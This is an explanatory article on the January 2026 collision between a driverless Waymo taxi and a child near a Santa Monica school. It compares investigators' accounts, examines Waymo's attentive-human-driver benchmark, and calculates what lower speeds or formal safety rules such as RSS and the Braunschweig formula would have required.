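On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had come out from behind a large SUV, much as the dummy does in the Euro NCAP test, and the car braked hard before hitting her. Her injuries were minor. Waymo presented the braking as evidence that its cars are safe, while critics questioned the car's speed before she appeared.

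### What happened on 24th Street

The most detailed account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NTSB investigators had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car. At about 8:30 a.m., the car, a Jaguar I-Pace, had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street. It turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). The weather was clear and the road was dry.

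Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane at the junction with Pearl Street. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went toward the front of her vehicle and crossed "at a rapid pace" between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, and the car stopped almost immediately. She then walked to the kerb.

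Only Waymo has reported an impact speed. According to its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. The NTSB confirms only the initial speed. Police initially reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), while the NTSB mentions minor injuries that did not require medical transport.

More importantly, the accounts differ on whether the SUV was double-parked or in a line of traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its own investigation five days after the collision. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo mentions only a tall SUV that had stopped. In the NTSB's later account,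 the SUV was part of a traffic queue, and the child had just gotten out of the car behind it.

In all the accounts, an SUV hid the girl from the approaching car. They differ on whether the SUV was double-parked or in a queue outside the school at drop-off time, which affects how predictable she was. A double-parked SUV could hide anyone or no one, but several children may be about to get out of the cars in a drop-off queue. Waymo's car had just dropped somebody off there. The NTSB's version is probably the more reliable because investigators worked from video, although they describe it as preliminary.

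Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the child was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has since outlined her actions, but it has not described how much of the queue the car's sensors could detect or how far from the Suburban the car was driving.

### The attentive driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo says that "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). It attributes the figure to a peer-reviewed model that it does not name.

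The model is almost certainly NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) described the two papers presenting its methods for comparing its cars with human drivers as "peer-reviewed". *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), a news report from June, attributes the 14 mph figure to the company's previous model, and NIEON is the established model that Waymo's new model builds on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, also linked the claim to NIEON soon after the collision.

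Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo uses the model:

1. The simulated human starts with the automated car's own movements, including its speed, up to the moment when a conflict arises.
2. A statistical model, fitted to data from real crashes and near-crashes, predicts how long an attentive driver would take to respond. The more abruptly the danger develops, the faster the response.
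3. The simulated human then brakes, with the deceleration rising by 30 m/s² every second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The software also tries swerving to each side.

The reference driver therefore cannot slow down before the child appears. It is travelling at the same 17 mph as Waymo's car and can differ only in when it reacts. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that the model does not account for "managing occlusions" and that its results show only how well a car responds once a conflict has begun.

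The results can be odd. In one fatal crash they reconstructed, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. The simulated human driver was given the same speed as Waymo's car, which was driving at the limit, and ended up with a slightly higher risk of serious injury than in the original crash.

Waymo's two impact speeds also imply roughly how much slower the simulated human reacted. Suppose the I-Pace and the NIEON driver brake the same way and hit the girl at the same spot. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 4.1 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 2.1 m. The simulated human therefore starts braking about 1.9 m later, a delay of 0.25 s at 17 mph.

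It is quite believable that a machine would react a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person, but the exact figure depends on how quickly the simulated human is set to respond. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo can adjust this setting, much like choosing a different percentile of drivers, and that it uses a stricter setting for pedestrians than for vehicles. In its statement about Santa Monica, Waymo does not give the response time behind the 14 mph figure.

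Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that reaction speed is the wrong comparison. He argues that a careful and competent driver, the standard that the new UN rules also use, would have taken extra care near the school before any child came into view. He considers a child stepping out between vehicles there an ordinary event: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff". He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and that a good driver might have avoided the street.

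In Waymo's defence, its car was travelling 8 mph below the 25 mph limit, and studies of driving beside parked cars suggest that many people would not have slowed down that much. A person who drove at 25 mph and reacted like the simulated human would have had almost no time to brake. Waymo's car may well have done better than a typical driver, but the 14 mph figure doesn't show this because it doesn't take into account how fast people drive past a school queue.

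Waymo's own research suggests that the speed before a conflict matters more than the reaction afterwards. Scanlon and colleagues simulated 36 avoidable crashes in which Waymo's software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. Ordinary careful driving prevented 20 of them without an emergency manoeuvre. In the other 16, emergency braking or steering by Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions, and the simulated human prevented 10. The difference in reactions, which the NIEON comparison measures, was therefore two collisions, and the comparison counts the 20 as avoided by both drivers.

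Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model that can anticipate a risk and act before a conflict develops. The announcement does not apply it to the Santa Monica collision. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), the research behind ReD, tested the model on three conflicts between vehicles: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that crosses into the lane and a car that fails to yield at a junction. None involved a pedestrian. The simulated driver expects others to follow traffic norms until their movements suggest otherwise. If ReD made the same assumption about children it could not see, it might also drive past the Suburban at 17 mph.

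### One mile per hour

Waymo's figures also show how little slower the car would have had to be. At a constant deceleration, braking over a given distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. If the car had started braking at the same point and just as hard, it would have stopped at the point of impact from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9\ \text{mph}$$

or about 26 km/h. The shortfall in distance was similarly small. A car at 6 mph that is braking at 8 m/s² needs only another 0.45 m to stop.

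This calculation ignores several things:

- **The distance covered before braking.** A slower car travels less far between detecting the girl and braking. If that delay was 0.3 s, about 16.2 mph would have been slow enough.
- **The car's position when she appeared.** A car that had driven more slowly all the way from the corner would have been farther back. It would probably have had more room, but a slower car that happened to be closer could still have hit her.
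- **The girl's own movement.** She came from the car's left and had crossed nearly its whole width when the right headlight area hit her. At 10 km/h, she would have been clear in roughly another 0.2 s, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping.
- **Rounding.** Waymo gives "approximately" 17 mph and "under" 6 mph. An actual starting speed of 16.5 or 17.5 mph would change the result by about half a mile per hour.

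Most of these points suggest that a slightly lower speed would have been enough, but nobody outside the investigations can be sure without the car's recorded data.

The same method shows what would have happened to an attentive human who drove more slowly. The table assumes that the human starts braking 0.25 s after Waymo's car would have, and that both brake like the NIEON driver.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed, Waymo's car | Impact speed, attentive human |
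|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph (26 km/h) | stops | 12 mph |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | stops | 10 mph |
| 14 mph (23 km/h) | stops | 8 mph |
| 13 mph (21 km/h) | stops | 4 mph |
| 12 mph (19 km/h) | stops | stops |

A person with slower reactions who passed the queue at 12 mph would therefore have done better than Waymo's car did at 17 mph, but this comparison isn't possible with NIEON.

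The collision happened about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. If the car began braking about 4 m before the impact, it had left the zone only about a second earlier. It could have obeyed the zone's lower limit and then accelerated gently, at 0.8 m/s², to reach 17 mph over the 8 m before it braked. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside the zone, so there is no basis for saying that it broke the limit. But the queue extended past the end of the zone, and if the car had stayed at 15 mph until it had passed the last vehicle, it would have stopped in time by the simple calculation.

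### Applying RSS and the Braunschweig formula

The public documents do not identify the safety model in Waymo's car, so applying RSS or the Braunschweig formula shows only how the collision would be assessed under each.

Waymo's car apparently met the braking condition in Mobileye's 2018 rule. It almost certainly failed the average-speed condition, which requires the car's average speed between the exposure time and the collision to be lower than the pedestrian's. A car slowing steadily from 17 to 6 mph averages 11.5 mph (5.1 m/s), and including the time before the brakes acted would raise that average. For the car to meet the condition, the girl would have had to cross faster than that, but the fastest jaywalker in IEEE's review ran at 4.6 m/s. The NTSB gives neither her speed nor the exposure time, but no likely value of either would change the result.

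The sixth version of the RSS paper again leads to the opposite verdict, unless a regulator had set stricter limits near schools. Under the 2018 rule, the car could also be responsible simply for passing the queue unreasonably fast, but Mobileye does not define what speed is unreasonable.

For the Braunschweig formula, the collision point is level with the rear of the Suburban. With a response time of 1 s and braking of 6.5 m/s², a car at 17 mph needs

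$$7.6 + \frac{7.6^2}{2 \times 6.5} \approx 12\ \text{m}$$

to stop. If a hidden person could reach its path in time, the car would have to start slowing at least 12 m before the gap and keep slowing as it approached.

The limit applied only if the girl's hiding place was close enough to the car's path, and that distance is unknown. The table shows the distance beyond which the car could have continued at 17 mph under the formula.

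| Assumptions | Distance needed to continue at 17 mph |
|---|---|
| Person walking at 1.6 m/s, 0.5 s response | 1.7 m |
| Person walking at 1.6 m/s, 1 s response | 2.5 m |
| Child running at 10 km/h, 1 s response | 4.4 m |

Two cars of this size in the middle of adjacent lanes 3.5 m wide would be about 1.5 m apart. At that distance, the car would have been going too fast under all three sets of assumptions. With the quicker response, it would have had to slow to about 13 mph, and with a response time of 1 s, almost to a standstill until its sensors could detect what was in the gap. If 24th Street is much wider than this, the formula might not have required the car to slow down for someone walking. Even then, the assumed speed would have been too low for a child crossing quickly.

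The EU's rule that a car must slow by at least 20 km/h for an obstructed pedestrian does not apply in California. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph is a reduction of just under 18 km/h, so Waymo's car would have met the rule only if the impact speed was below about 4.6 mph.

### What the investigators are asking

NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was close to the school during drop-off and young pedestrians were present. The agency is also examining how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system.

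This question is about the period before the girl came into view, so evidence of a faster reaction does not answer it. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, the car's speeds and planned paths, and an explanation of the decisions that led to the collision. It also asked how Waymo's cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children. Waymo has replied, but its answers are redacted in the public copy. They probably include the car's distance from the Suburban and when the car detected the girl, the two values that would most improve the calculations above.

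The NTSB published its preliminary report on 3 March 2026 and said all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. It still has to determine the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published any conclusions.

A newer, separate NHTSA inquiry also involves Waymo and schoolchildren. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the agency opened a recall query into how 2,895 of the company's vehicles behave around school buses.
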